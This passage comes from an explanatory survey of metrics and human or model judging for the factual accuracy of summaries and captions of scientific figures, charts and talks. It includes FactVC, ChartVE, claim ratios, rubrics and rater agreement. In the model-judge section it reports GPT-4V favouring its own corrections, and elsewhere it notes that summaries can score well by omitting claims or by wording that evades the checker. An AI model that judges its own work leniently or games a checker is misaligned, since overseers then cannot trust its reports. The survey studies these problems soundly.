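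coarse = cos(*v̄*, *t*)

fine = (1/*n*) ∑ⱼ maxᵢ cos(*v*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)

FactVC = 0.25 × coarse + 0.75 × fine.

Liu and Wan also fine-tuned CLIP to score correct video captions higher than altered copies. A program made each copy by changing a person, action, object, colour or number in the correct caption.

*What Is That Talk About?* multiplies FactVC by 100 and describes the results as percentages, but a score of 75 does not mean that 75% of the statements are correct. A coarse score of 0.60 and a fine score of 0.80 would give 0.75, and neither score is a count of statements. The table shows the difference in Liu and Wan's own results for five captioning systems. It gives each system's FactVC score and the share of its sentences that three graduate students judged free of factual errors. FactVC used both the video and human-written captions here.

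| System | Sentences without an error | FactVC × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PDVC-gt | 55.3% | 64.6 |
| PDVC-pred | 51.3% | 64.4 |
| COOT | 44.6% | 62.8 |
| Song | 44.3% | 61.0 |
| MART | 41.3% | 58.1 |

FactVC ranked the systems correctly, but it scored each one higher than its share of correct sentences. Its scores also spanned a narrower range, 6.5 points compared with 14. Scores for single captions are less reliable. One caption about a child washing dishes had an error in each of its three sentences but scored 50 when FactVC used only the video. Across the 1,000 captions, this version's scores had a correlation of only 0.46 with the human ratings, though that was much higher than ROUGE's.

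The wrong number in the example would hardly affect the score. It is one of 18 words, so if its best match fell by 0.2, the fine part would fall by about 0.01. If the coarse part did not change, the whole score would fall by less than one point out of 100.

Summaries of recorded talks are harder to check, because the fact in question may be one cell of a table on a slide. If the sampled frames miss the slide, FactVC cannot check the number. Even if they include it, the digits may be too small to read. The version of CLIP that Liu and Wan chose works on images 224 pixels high, so a digit 30 pixels high on a 1,080-pixel slide shrinks to about six.

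A sharper image would not solve the problem, because FactVC uses one vector for the whole frame and matches each word separately. Suppose the slide lists 82% for Method A and 79% for Method B, and the summary swaps them. Every word still has a matching frame, and the fine part does not tie a number to its row. The coarse part uses the whole sentence, but a single vector for a crowded slide is unlikely to preserve every pairing of method and score. FactVC can plausibly detect that a summary belongs to a different talk, but it is not a reliable way to verify a table cell.

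Liu and Wan tested it on videos of everyday activities and cooking, where most errors concerned people, actions and objects. CLIP can recognise these in a picture, so the results are little evidence of how well it works on slides.

### Entailment

An entailment checker tests whether a statement follows from the source. SummaC and QAFactEval, two well-known checkers for text, work differently. SummaC compares each summary sentence with the source sentences to find one that entails it. QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source. For the summary sentence "Method A reaches 87% by round ten", it could generate the question "What accuracy does Method A reach by round ten?" If the source gives the answer as 82%, the mismatch lowers the score.

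Both need a text to compare with the summary, and a chart alone does not provide one. In the CHOCOLATE study, Huang and colleagues therefore trained a checker called ChartVE to compare a sentence directly with a chart image.

They made its training data from existing collections. For correct statements, they used sentences from human-written chart captions and turned pairs of questions and answers about charts into statements. For false ones, a program altered the correct statements in three ways:

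- It replaced a value or label with another from the same column of the chart's data table, as in "Method B reaches 82%".
- It reversed a word for a trend, as in "Accuracy falls for both methods".
- It paired the chart with a sentence about a different chart.

This produced about 595,000 examples, of which about 522,000 were for training. The researchers used them to fine-tune UniChart, a small chart-reading model, to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the image entails a statement. Before it answers, the model assigns a raw score to each possible word. If *l*_yes and *l*_no are the raw scores for "yes" and "no", the entailment score of a sentence is

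*s* = e^(*l*_yes) / (e^(*l*_yes) + e^(*l*_no)).

This formula, called a softmax, turns the two raw scores into a number between 0 and 1. The score for the whole caption is the lowest score of any sentence. With invented raw scores, the example works out like this:

| Sentence | "Yes" | "No" | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises for both methods. | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Method A reaches 87% by round ten. | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
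| Method B finishes lower, at 79%. | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The caption scores 0.18, the lowest of its three sentence scores. Averaging them would give 0.67, because the two correct sentences would offset the error in the third. But with the minimum, a caption with one error can score the same as a caption with five. Adding a sentence can never raise the score, and if ChartVE wrongly gives one correct sentence a low score, the whole caption gets a low score. ChartVE also scores each sentence separately, so it scores the last one without the context that shows what "lower" refers to.

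Huang and colleagues tested the checkers by comparing the checkers' scores with the human labels in CHOCOLATE, where most captions contained an error. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of caption pairs that the checker and the people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

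| Checker | Captions by GPT-4V and Bard | Captions by fine-tuned models | Captions by DePlot + GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartVE | 0.178 | 0.215 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4V | 0.157 | 0.215 | 0.205 |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| QAFactEval | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.002 | 0.214 | 0.057 |
| SummaC | −0.011 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| Bard | −0.014 | 0.291 | 0.105 |

ChartVE did best on captions by the general models GPT-4V and Bard, but agreement was still weak, with a tau of 0.178. If there were no ties, ChartVE would have put about 59% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. Ties in the human labels probably make the true share somewhat higher.

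SummaC and QAFactEval were close to zero in every column. They compared each caption with a reference caption rather than with the chart, so a correct statement would look unsupported if the reference omitted it. These results do not show how well they work when the whole source is text.

Fine-tuned models' errors were easier to detect because they included more nonsense and statements unrelated to the chart. Errors by GPT-4V and Bard more often involved misreading a point's position against an axis. ChartVE's training may not have prepared it well for these errors, since the wrong values in its training examples come from elsewhere in the same table, whereas a model that misreads an axis can write 87 when that number is not in the data. None of the three alterations produced errors of magnitude, such as calling a slight rise "sharp".

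ChartVE also did poorly on captions by DePlot and GPT-4. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because those captions sometimes use words such as "columns" and "entries", which ChartVE had not seen in training. Most of the charts were bar and line charts, so ChartVE's accuracy on other kinds of scientific figure is unknown.

### Atomic claims

A sentence can contain several facts, so many newer measures first divide the summary into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. A second step checks each claim against the source. The score is the share that the source supports:

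supported-claims ratio = number of supported claims / total number of claims.

The example contains five claims:

1. Method A's accuracy rises.
2. Method B's accuracy rises.
3. Method A reaches 87% by round ten.
4. Method B finishes at 79%.
5. Method B finishes lower than Method A.

Only the third claim is wrong, so the ratio is 4/5, or 0.80. Unlike a FactVC score, this ratio is the share of claims that are correct, and checking each claim shows which one to correct. But the result depends on how the program divides the text. If it treated each sentence as one claim, the ratio for the same summary would be 2/3, or 0.67. Scores from two systems are therefore comparable only if the same program divided both texts in the same way.

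*Measuring What Matters Beyond Text* (Ali, Mollá-Aliod and Naseem, 2026) uses this ratio in *MM-Eval*, a measure for news summaries that combine text with selected pictures. One language model divides the text into claims, another marks each claim as supported or unsupported, and the program calculates the ratio. MM-Eval also rates the summary's coherence, fluency and relevance, rates how well the pictures suit the text, and measures how varied the pictures are.

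Ali and colleagues chose the weights to make the total match people's ratings of overall quality as closely as possible. The ratio of supported claims received about 43% of the total weight, more than any other component. People gave consistency a similar priority in their ratings. None of the summaries with the lowest consistency rating received an overall rating of 4 or more out of 5, compared with 82% of those with the highest consistency rating.

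The total score had a Kendall's tau of 0.374 with human ratings of overall quality. This cannot be compared with ChartVE's lower tau, because the human judgements covered different qualities and material. Ali and colleagues recommend MM-Eval for broad comparisons, and human evaluation for comparing systems of similar quality.

For scientific figures, MM-Eval has a more basic weakness because it checks claims only against the source's text, not its images. If a paper gives Method A's 82% only in a chart, MM-Eval will treat that number as unsupported when a summary correctly reports it. If the paper's text wrongly says 87%, a summary that repeats the error will get full credit. The part of MM-Eval that examines pictures rates their relevance to the text, so it does not check numbers either.

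The 2026 study of VISTA talks had the same weakness with slides, but the ChartFI study avoided it by showing the chart itself to the model that checked the statements.

An earlier method combines the claims differently. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, had a language model divide a summary into claims and estimate the probability *p* that the source supports each one. For GPT-4, they used the probability that the model gave to the answer "Yes". If the claims are independent, the probability that the whole summary is right is

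*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

The program then labels the summary as hallucinated if *P* is below a chosen threshold. (The paper says "greater than", which must be a slip, since a high *P* means that the summary is probably right.)

George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on HaluEval, a collection in which each document has one correct summary and one with a subtle hallucination. With GPT-4, the method was right 76.2% of the time, only slightly better than the 75.5% from reasoning about the whole summary at once. The weaker ChatGPT improved more, from 61.2% to 71.2%. When ChatGPT had to list and check all the claims in a single reply, it scored only 63.3%, so the benefit seems to come from checking each claim in a separate request.

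They then applied the method to summaries that used the abstracts of eight papers to answer a question. To save computation, they treated each sentence as one claim and checked it only against the abstracts it cited. GPT-4, used as the checker, flagged an average of 1.26 hallucinations in its own summaries, 0.93 in ChatGPT's and 2.32 in Claude 2's.

George and Stuhlmüller then inspected about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they reduced all the counts by a third, to 0.84, 0.62 and 1.55. This correction assumes that the same share of "unsupported" verdicts was wrong for each model. These models all date from 2023.

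The check did find errors that a casual reader would miss. One abstract said a study investigated whether certain family doctors secured shorter waiting times for their patients, but did not give the result. The summary said the study "found" that they did. A word-overlap measure would hardly register this change, because almost all the words are the same.

The objections to unsupported claims can also help a model revise its summary. When GPT-4 received them, the adjusted count in its summaries fell from 0.84 to 0.46, whereas simply asking GPT-4 to find and correct its own false claims increased the number of detected hallucinations. The same kind of checker produced both the objections and the final count, so part of the improvement may come from wording that the checker is less likely to flag.

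Averages, minimums and products all reward a summary for saying very little. The table uses the invented ChartVE scores for the summary with the wrong number, changes the score of the second sentence to 0.90 for the correct version, and gives a nearly empty summary a score of 0.99:

| Summary | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences, with 87% | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Three sentences, with 82% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
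| "The chart compares two methods." | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The nearly empty summary scores highest under every method, although it gives no results. Multiplying the claim probabilities penalises long summaries the most. If every claim has a probability of 0.98, a summary with three claims scores 0.94 and one with 20 scores 0.67. Like the error rate per caption in CHOCOLATE, the product can therefore make a model look worse just because it writes more.

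Ali and colleagues describe the supported-claims ratio as insensitive to length. It has no built-in penalty for long texts, but a model can still raise its score by leaving out every claim that is hard to verify. To prevent this, a measure also has to check whether the summary contains the information the reader needs.

### Rubrics

A rubric sets out in advance what a good answer should contain. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, used rubrics in FACTS Multimodal, a test with 1,522 questions about photographs, charts and other images. For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked some of them as essential. A model judge then makes two checks:

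- **Coverage:** Does the answer include the essential facts? The judge calculates the share that the answer contains, and the researchers used 50% as the dividing line when they compared its verdicts with people's.
- **No contradiction:** Does anything in the answer conflict with the rubric, the image or common knowledge? Facts that are not essential count here too.

An answer is accurate only if it passes both. For the chart in the example, the essential facts could be that Method A reaches 82%, that Method B reaches 79% and that Method A finishes ahead:

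| Summary | Essential facts covered | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences, with 87% | 2 of 3 | Yes | Fail |
| Three sentences, with 82% | 3 of 3 | No | Pass |
| "The chart compares two methods." | 0 of 3 | No | Fail |

Unlike the averages, minimums and products of claim scores, this test ranks the correct summary above both others. It can also be very strict. In one example from the paper, a model's description of a mural of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white letters on the mural, when the name was in black letters below it.

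Cheng and colleagues published these scores in December 2025:

| Model | Coverage (%) | No contradiction (%) | Accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4 | 57.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.8 | 65.1 | 41.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 51.1 | 39.2 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8 | 32.0 | 25.7 |

The two checks rank the models differently. GPT-5 mini contradicted the facts least often but came fifth of the 15 models overall, because it left out essential facts more often than the Gemini models did. If the coverage column gives the share of answers that passed, about 24% of GPT-5 mini's answers contained no contradiction but were too incomplete to count as accurate, so a test for contradictions alone would have passed them. About 21% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers covered the essential facts but also included a contradiction.

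The top score had not changed by 25 March 2026, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first of 21 models with 46.86%. This ranking predates the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, so it does not show what the best current models can do.

These scores also don't measure how often models make errors when summarising scientific figures. Many of the questions require outside knowledge, such as the year a railway introduced the locomotive in a photograph, so a model can read an image correctly and still fail. The judge also makes mistakes. Human annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it flagged.

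For scientific summaries, this method's main gap is that it checks for contradictions but not for missing support. If the model added "Method A did better because it had more training data" to the correct version of the example, the sentence would be a hallucination, because the chart does not show how much data either method had. But the sentence would not contradict the chart or the rubric, and the summary would still cover all three essential facts, so the summary could pass. A test of scientific summaries therefore needs both an atomic-claim check against the chart, which should mark the sentence as unsupported, and the rubric's coverage check, which would catch an empty summary.

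A judge that uses common knowledge as a standard may mark an accurate summary as wrong when the paper's result conflicts with what most people believe. Someone also has to write a rubric for every source, which is practical for a fixed test but not for each new paper.

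## Human raters and model judges

Researchers test automatic measures such as ChartVE and FactVC against human ratings, so unreliable ratings can make a poor measure look good. A rating's reliability depends on what the raters can see, how well they know the subject, and whether they have a list of errors to look for.

Raters need to see the source, because a rater who has only the paper's abstract cannot tell whether a number in a summary came from a slide or was made up. For the VISTA talks, raters watched each video, and in the CHOCOLATE study they compared each caption with its chart.

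Raters' knowledge of the subject is important because many errors look plausible. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked their question-answering system how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into regular use. A language-model developer who reviewed the answer noted that crucial information was missing. The paper's author could identify the missing information as the main early tests, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. Without them, the answer gave a false picture of the sequence of events.

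Raters look for the same things when they are given a list of errors. Huang and colleagues gave the CHOCOLATE raters a button for each type of error, with examples on the screen. Candidates first had to pass two qualification rounds by closely matching the researchers' own answers. The VISTA raters had only a general definition of a faithful summary as one that avoids contradictions, misinterpretations and unverified information. They scored each summary from 1 to 5, and each rater had to decide how many errors should lower a score from 4 to 3.

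### Agreement between raters

Both studies measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa. If *P*ₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

| | CHOCOLATE | VISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 5,323 sentences from chart captions | 250 summaries of 50 talks |
| Raters | Seven qualified crowd workers | Graduate students, three per talk |
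| Rating | Factual error or no error | Faithfulness from 1 to 5 |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.767 |

The VISTA raters had a higher kappa than the CHOCOLATE raters (0.767 against 0.63), but they may not have agreed more often. In CHOCOLATE, about half the sentences contained an error, so two raters would agree on about 50% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.63 means that they agreed on about 82%. *What Is That Talk About?* does not report how often the VISTA raters gave each score. If they used all five scores equally often, chance agreement would be 20%, and a kappa of 0.767 would mean that they agreed on about 81%. If they mostly used two or three of the scores, chance agreement would be higher, and the same kappa would mean that they agreed more often.

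The material also differed. The VISTA raters compared authors' abstracts with model-written summaries, some of which were much worse, and raters can agree more easily on large differences in quality than on whether a model slightly misread a bar in a chart.

The rating procedure can change how much raters agree, even when the material stays the same. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. Agreement among its expert raters rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second.

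### Errors that experts overlook

Raters who agree with each other can all miss the same error. Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied what scientists notice when they check answers about their own papers, where they are about as expert as a rater can be.

In the first stage, two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers and commented on the system's answers. The research team then sorted the faults into 20 patterns in seven categories:

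| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Differences "as large as 16%" where the paper has 1–14% |
| Hallucination | A reference to page 13 of a ten-page article |
| Incomplete answer | Four microphone measurements without the conditions that give them meaning |
| Misinterpreted question | The uses of a diffractive optic, when the question was how people make one |
| Poor synthesis | A theme "in all three papers" when there were four |
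| Formatting problem | A simple question answered at great length |
| System failure | A claim that the paper gives no results, although a table contains them |

The wrong expansion of "BVI" also came from this stage, and the team classed it as a hallucination.

In the second stage, ten other scientists each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a checklist of 34 questions based on the categories. The table shows how many scientists reported each kind of error.

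| Error | Commenting freely | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Missing references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists were good at finding substantive errors without help. Only one set out to check the citations, and another noticed a false one by chance because it got the scientist's own name wrong. The size of the checklist's effect is uncertain because only five scientists, not eight, are named in the paper's text as having found false citations with it.

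The scientists always used the checklist second, so they also had more time and a second look. That could explain some of the extra errors they found, but it does not easily explain why detections of fabricated citations increased so much more than those of any other error. The scientists also found the checklist tiring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest having software check citations, page numbers and notation, and having experts look for errors that require understanding.

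The study used a small, text-only system that answered questions rather than writing summaries. A summary of a single paper contains few citations, but it may well contain dataset names and participant counts, which a rater reading for the main argument could skip in the same way.

### Helpful captions and correct captions

In many studies, raters choose the text they prefer or find most helpful, but a text can be helpful without being correct. *GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of 3,600 captions, six for each of 600 charts from computer science papers. One of the six was by the paper's authors and five were by older captioning systems. Fifteen doctoral students ranked each chart's captions by how well they helped a reader understand the figure. Twenty undergraduates answered "yes", "no" or "unsure"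 when asked whether each caption was helpful.

The researchers then had language models score each caption from 1 to 6, based on the caption and the paragraphs that mention the figure. The table shows the Kendall's tau correlation between each set of ratings and the doctoral students' rankings.

| Rater | Tau |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, shown examples of good and bad captions | 0.429 |
| GPT-4 | 0.401 |
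| GPT-3.5 | 0.370 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.342 |
| Undergraduates | 0.195 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.401 would mean that GPT-4 ordered about 70% of pairs the same way as the doctoral students. Two doctoral students who ranked the same ten figures had a tau of 0.427 with each other, so GPT-4 came close to the agreement between experts, although ten figures are a small sample. The undergraduates' low score is partly due to the method, because with only three possible answers for six captions, some captions must tie.

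Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the caption and the paragraphs but not the figure. When they also withheld the paragraphs, its tau fell from 0.399 to 0.125, so it was mainly judging how well the caption summarised the text. A caption that repeats an error in the paragraphs could therefore still get the top score. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may rate inaccurate captions highly.

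The doctoral students' rankings also reflected more than accuracy. Most said they gave accuracy priority, but some cared more about how well a caption summed up the figure, and others about how much information it contained. Huang and colleagues, the SciCap team, later wrote that experts "prioritized numerical precision and technical detail". The original data give little support for this claim. The doctoral students' rankings correlated at only 0.11 with whether a caption stated any numbers, compared with 0.30 for whether it used words from the figure.

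The SciCap team's first public challenge, in 2023, led to a larger comparison in which professional editors preferred GPT-4V's captions to those of every other system and to the captions the papers' authors had written. This preference held across subjects and figure types, and for papers published after GPT-4V's reported training cutoff.

The authors' captions were not a high standard, since doctoral students in an earlier SciCap study had rated more than half of them unhelpful. Caption length may also have affected the judgements. In the 2024 challenge, people judged captions for 200 figures in two tracks. The competing systems' captions beat the authors' in the long-caption track but lost to them in the short-caption track.

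The team acknowledged in December 2025 that it had not fully checked captions against the figures, since it had aimed to help authors write captions and an author would be there to catch mistakes. The editors' preference is therefore weak evidence of factual consistency. An editor who does not check each value against the axis would probably prefer a clear, detailed caption with one wrong number to a vague but accurate one. In the CHOCOLATE study, also from 2023, more than half of GPT-4V's captions contained a factual error, but that rate cannot be applied to SciCap because the charts were different and GPT-4V did not have a paper's paragraphs to work from.

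### Models that judge their own work

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies use a model as the judge, but the model may favour its own output. In the CHOCOLATE study, GPT-4V judged captions before and after correction. GPT-4V itself had made some of the corrections, and the others came from C2TFEC, which first converts the chart into a table. The accompanying table gives the percentage of captions judged free of factual errors.

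| Captions written by | Originals, judged by people | Originals, judged by GPT-4V | GPT-4V's corrections, judged by GPT-4V | C2TFEC's corrections, judged by GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V and Bard | 19 | 51 | 61 | 36 |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 14 | 23 | 52 | 39 |
| Fine-tuned models | 19 | 25 | 75 | 56 |

GPT-4V rated its own corrections highest in every group. In the first group, it rated C2TFEC's corrections below the uncorrected captions. Human raters preferred C2TFEC's corrections to GPT-4V's.

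Huang and colleagues call this self-enhancement bias, but the model could also be repeating its own misreadings. A model that reads 82 as 87 when it writes a caption will probably read 87 again when it checks the caption. GPT-4V also judged the originals in the first group, about half of which were its own, far too generously, but its judgements were much closer to those of the human raters on the other two groups. Favouritism and repeated misreadings would both produce this pattern. Using a different model as judge would remove the favouritism, but that model could still misread the chart in the same way.

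The SciCap result avoids this problem because none of the 3,600 captions came from a large language model. For the same reason, it does not show how well GPT-4 would judge captions by models like itself.

Model judges do not always favour their own output. On VISTA, GPT-o1 rated summaries of the same 50 talks as the human raters and agreed with their average faithfulness scores at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.732. It then rated summaries of all the test talks and gave its own the lowest scores. The human raters had also ranked GPT-o1's summaries last most often.

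This agreement with human raters is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears. The 250 summaries came from five sources that differed greatly in quality and style. One set was the original author-written abstracts, three came from models trained on abstracts, and the fifth came from GPT-o1, which had no such training. A judge could agree well with people just by recognising which summaries read like an abstract, without finding any of the errors that people found. *What Is That Talk About?* does not report agreement within each source, which would be a better test. GPT-o1 also raised false alarms when the researchers used it to check whether each abstract matched its talk. It flagged 39 pairs, and human reviewers rejected every one.

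### Repeated ratings

A model judge may also rate the same summary differently from one run to the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier gave three open models the same summaries three times, with the same prompt and settings. In one test, the models labelled news summaries from the SummaC collection as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. The researchers measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 counts as good.

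They also compared the verdicts with human labels. The accuracy below is the average of the model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Agreement with itself | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
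| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off random sampling makes a model give the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong, and these judges became slightly less accurate. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points but tripled the cost.

The instability matters most for single verdicts. Qwen's overall accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points from run to run, because verdicts that changed from right to wrong were largely offset by others that changed from wrong to right. A comparison of two systems over thousands of summaries can therefore be quite stable, even though the model may give a different verdict on a single summary when asked again.

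Agreement also depends on the question. When the models chose the better of two chatbot conversations, Qwen's alpha fell to 0.56, and the model gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. It is not known whether people would be more consistent, because the existing collections do not record whether raters repeat their own verdicts. All the material was text, so the results do not measure any further variation from reading figures.

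### Checking claims against figures

A model judge for scientific summaries has to decide whether a figure supports a claim. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 469,264 claims about figures in medical and general scientific papers. Language models extracted the claims from the papers and altered some to make them false. The model being tested receives each claim with the figure and its caption.

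For the medical papers, the researchers altered claims in seven ways. The table shows the percentage of altered claims that two small open models recognised as false.

| What changed | Example | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | "No evidence of" becomes "evidence of" | 85.8 | 60.0 |
| Certainty | "Suspicious for" becomes "diagnostic of" | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| Number | 2 cm becomes 4 cm | 79.0 | 37.7 |
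| Diagnosis | Cancer becomes infection | 74.8 | 37.4 |
| Attribute | Significant swelling becomes minimal | 74.8 | 35.3 |
| Location | One part of the brain becomes its neighbour | 61.6 | 20.5 |
| Direction | A > B becomes B > A | 48.2 | 21.4 |

The paper's abstract says that "top models" fall from 85.8% to 61.6% on harder changes, but both figures belong to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That model scored even lower, 48.2%, on reversed comparisons, and comparisons are among the most common claims in a summary of results. The certainty row is unreliable because every model's score in it is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests it contains very few claims.

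A judge with this weakness can approve most hallucinations and still have high overall accuracy. InternVL3 missed most of the false medical claims, yet it scored 76.8% across all the medical claims, true and false, ahead of Qwen's 71.3%. This is possible only if most of the claims were true and InternVL3 accepted nearly all of them.

The medical results are also weaker evidence of how well models read figures than they seem. Ansari and colleagues tried to remove claims that a model could check from the caption alone, but Qwen's macro-F1 was almost as high without the image (68.1) as with it (70.4). Removing the image lowered the score much more for the general scientific papers, from 68.1 to 52.2.

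Experts found the task hard too. Pairs of experts who judged 200 claims without seeing the reference answers agreed on 79.6% of the general claims and 65.4% of the medical ones. If they used the two possible verdicts equally often, their agreement on medical claims corresponds to a kappa of about 0.31. When other raters saw the reference answers, they accepted 79.2% of those for general claims and 84.9% of those for medical claims. Some of the reference answers are therefore probably wrong, and even a perfect judge would score well below 100%.

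Ansari and colleagues also had models explain their verdicts, then had a model judge and human experts rate the explanations. The judge, DeepSeek-3.2, gave GPT-5-mini's medical explanations 9.43 out of 10 for correctness and Qwen's 7.19. The experts, who rated a mixture of medical and general explanations for faithfulness, gave GPT-5-mini 3.54 out of 5 and Qwen 3.38. Correctness and faithfulness are slightly different criteria, but the experts scored the two models much closer together and gave GPT-5-mini a much lower share of the maximum score.

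GPT-5-mini, from 2025, was the newest model tested and scored 67.3% on the medical claims and 59.3% on the general ones. Current leading models would probably do much better, given their progress on chart questions. Fine-tuning on M2-Verify raised Llama 3.2's score on mathematics papers by 28.9 points, although the model may partly have learned to recognise how the researchers' models write false claims.

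Invented errors may differ from those in real papers. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) built *PRISMM-Bench* from mistakes that peer reviewers had pointed out in papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They searched 18,009 reviews of rejected or withdrawn papers and confirmed 384 inconsistencies by hand. The most common were within a single figure (23.7%) or between a figure and the text (21.9%).

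Such conflicts are a problem for anyone rating a summary, because a statement can agree with one part of the source and contradict another. Reviewers flagged at least one such conflict in 17% of the papers submitted to ICLR in 2025.

The benchmark has three multiple-choice tasks. The model must identify the inconsistency, choose a way to fix it, or pick the figure or table that conflicts with a given one. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

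In a trial of the first task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.6% without seeing any of the paper, because the wording of the answer options gave the answer away. Selch and colleagues rewrote the options in a fixed, form-like structure, which lowered that score to 34.0%. With the new options and the relevant material, 21 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 27.8% and 53.9%. The large open models reached around 40%.

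If a model guesses at random whenever it cannot identify the correct answer, a score of 53.9% means that it identified about 39% of the answers without guessing. Every question in PRISMM-Bench states that an inconsistency exists, whereas in ordinary checking a model would first have to detect one.
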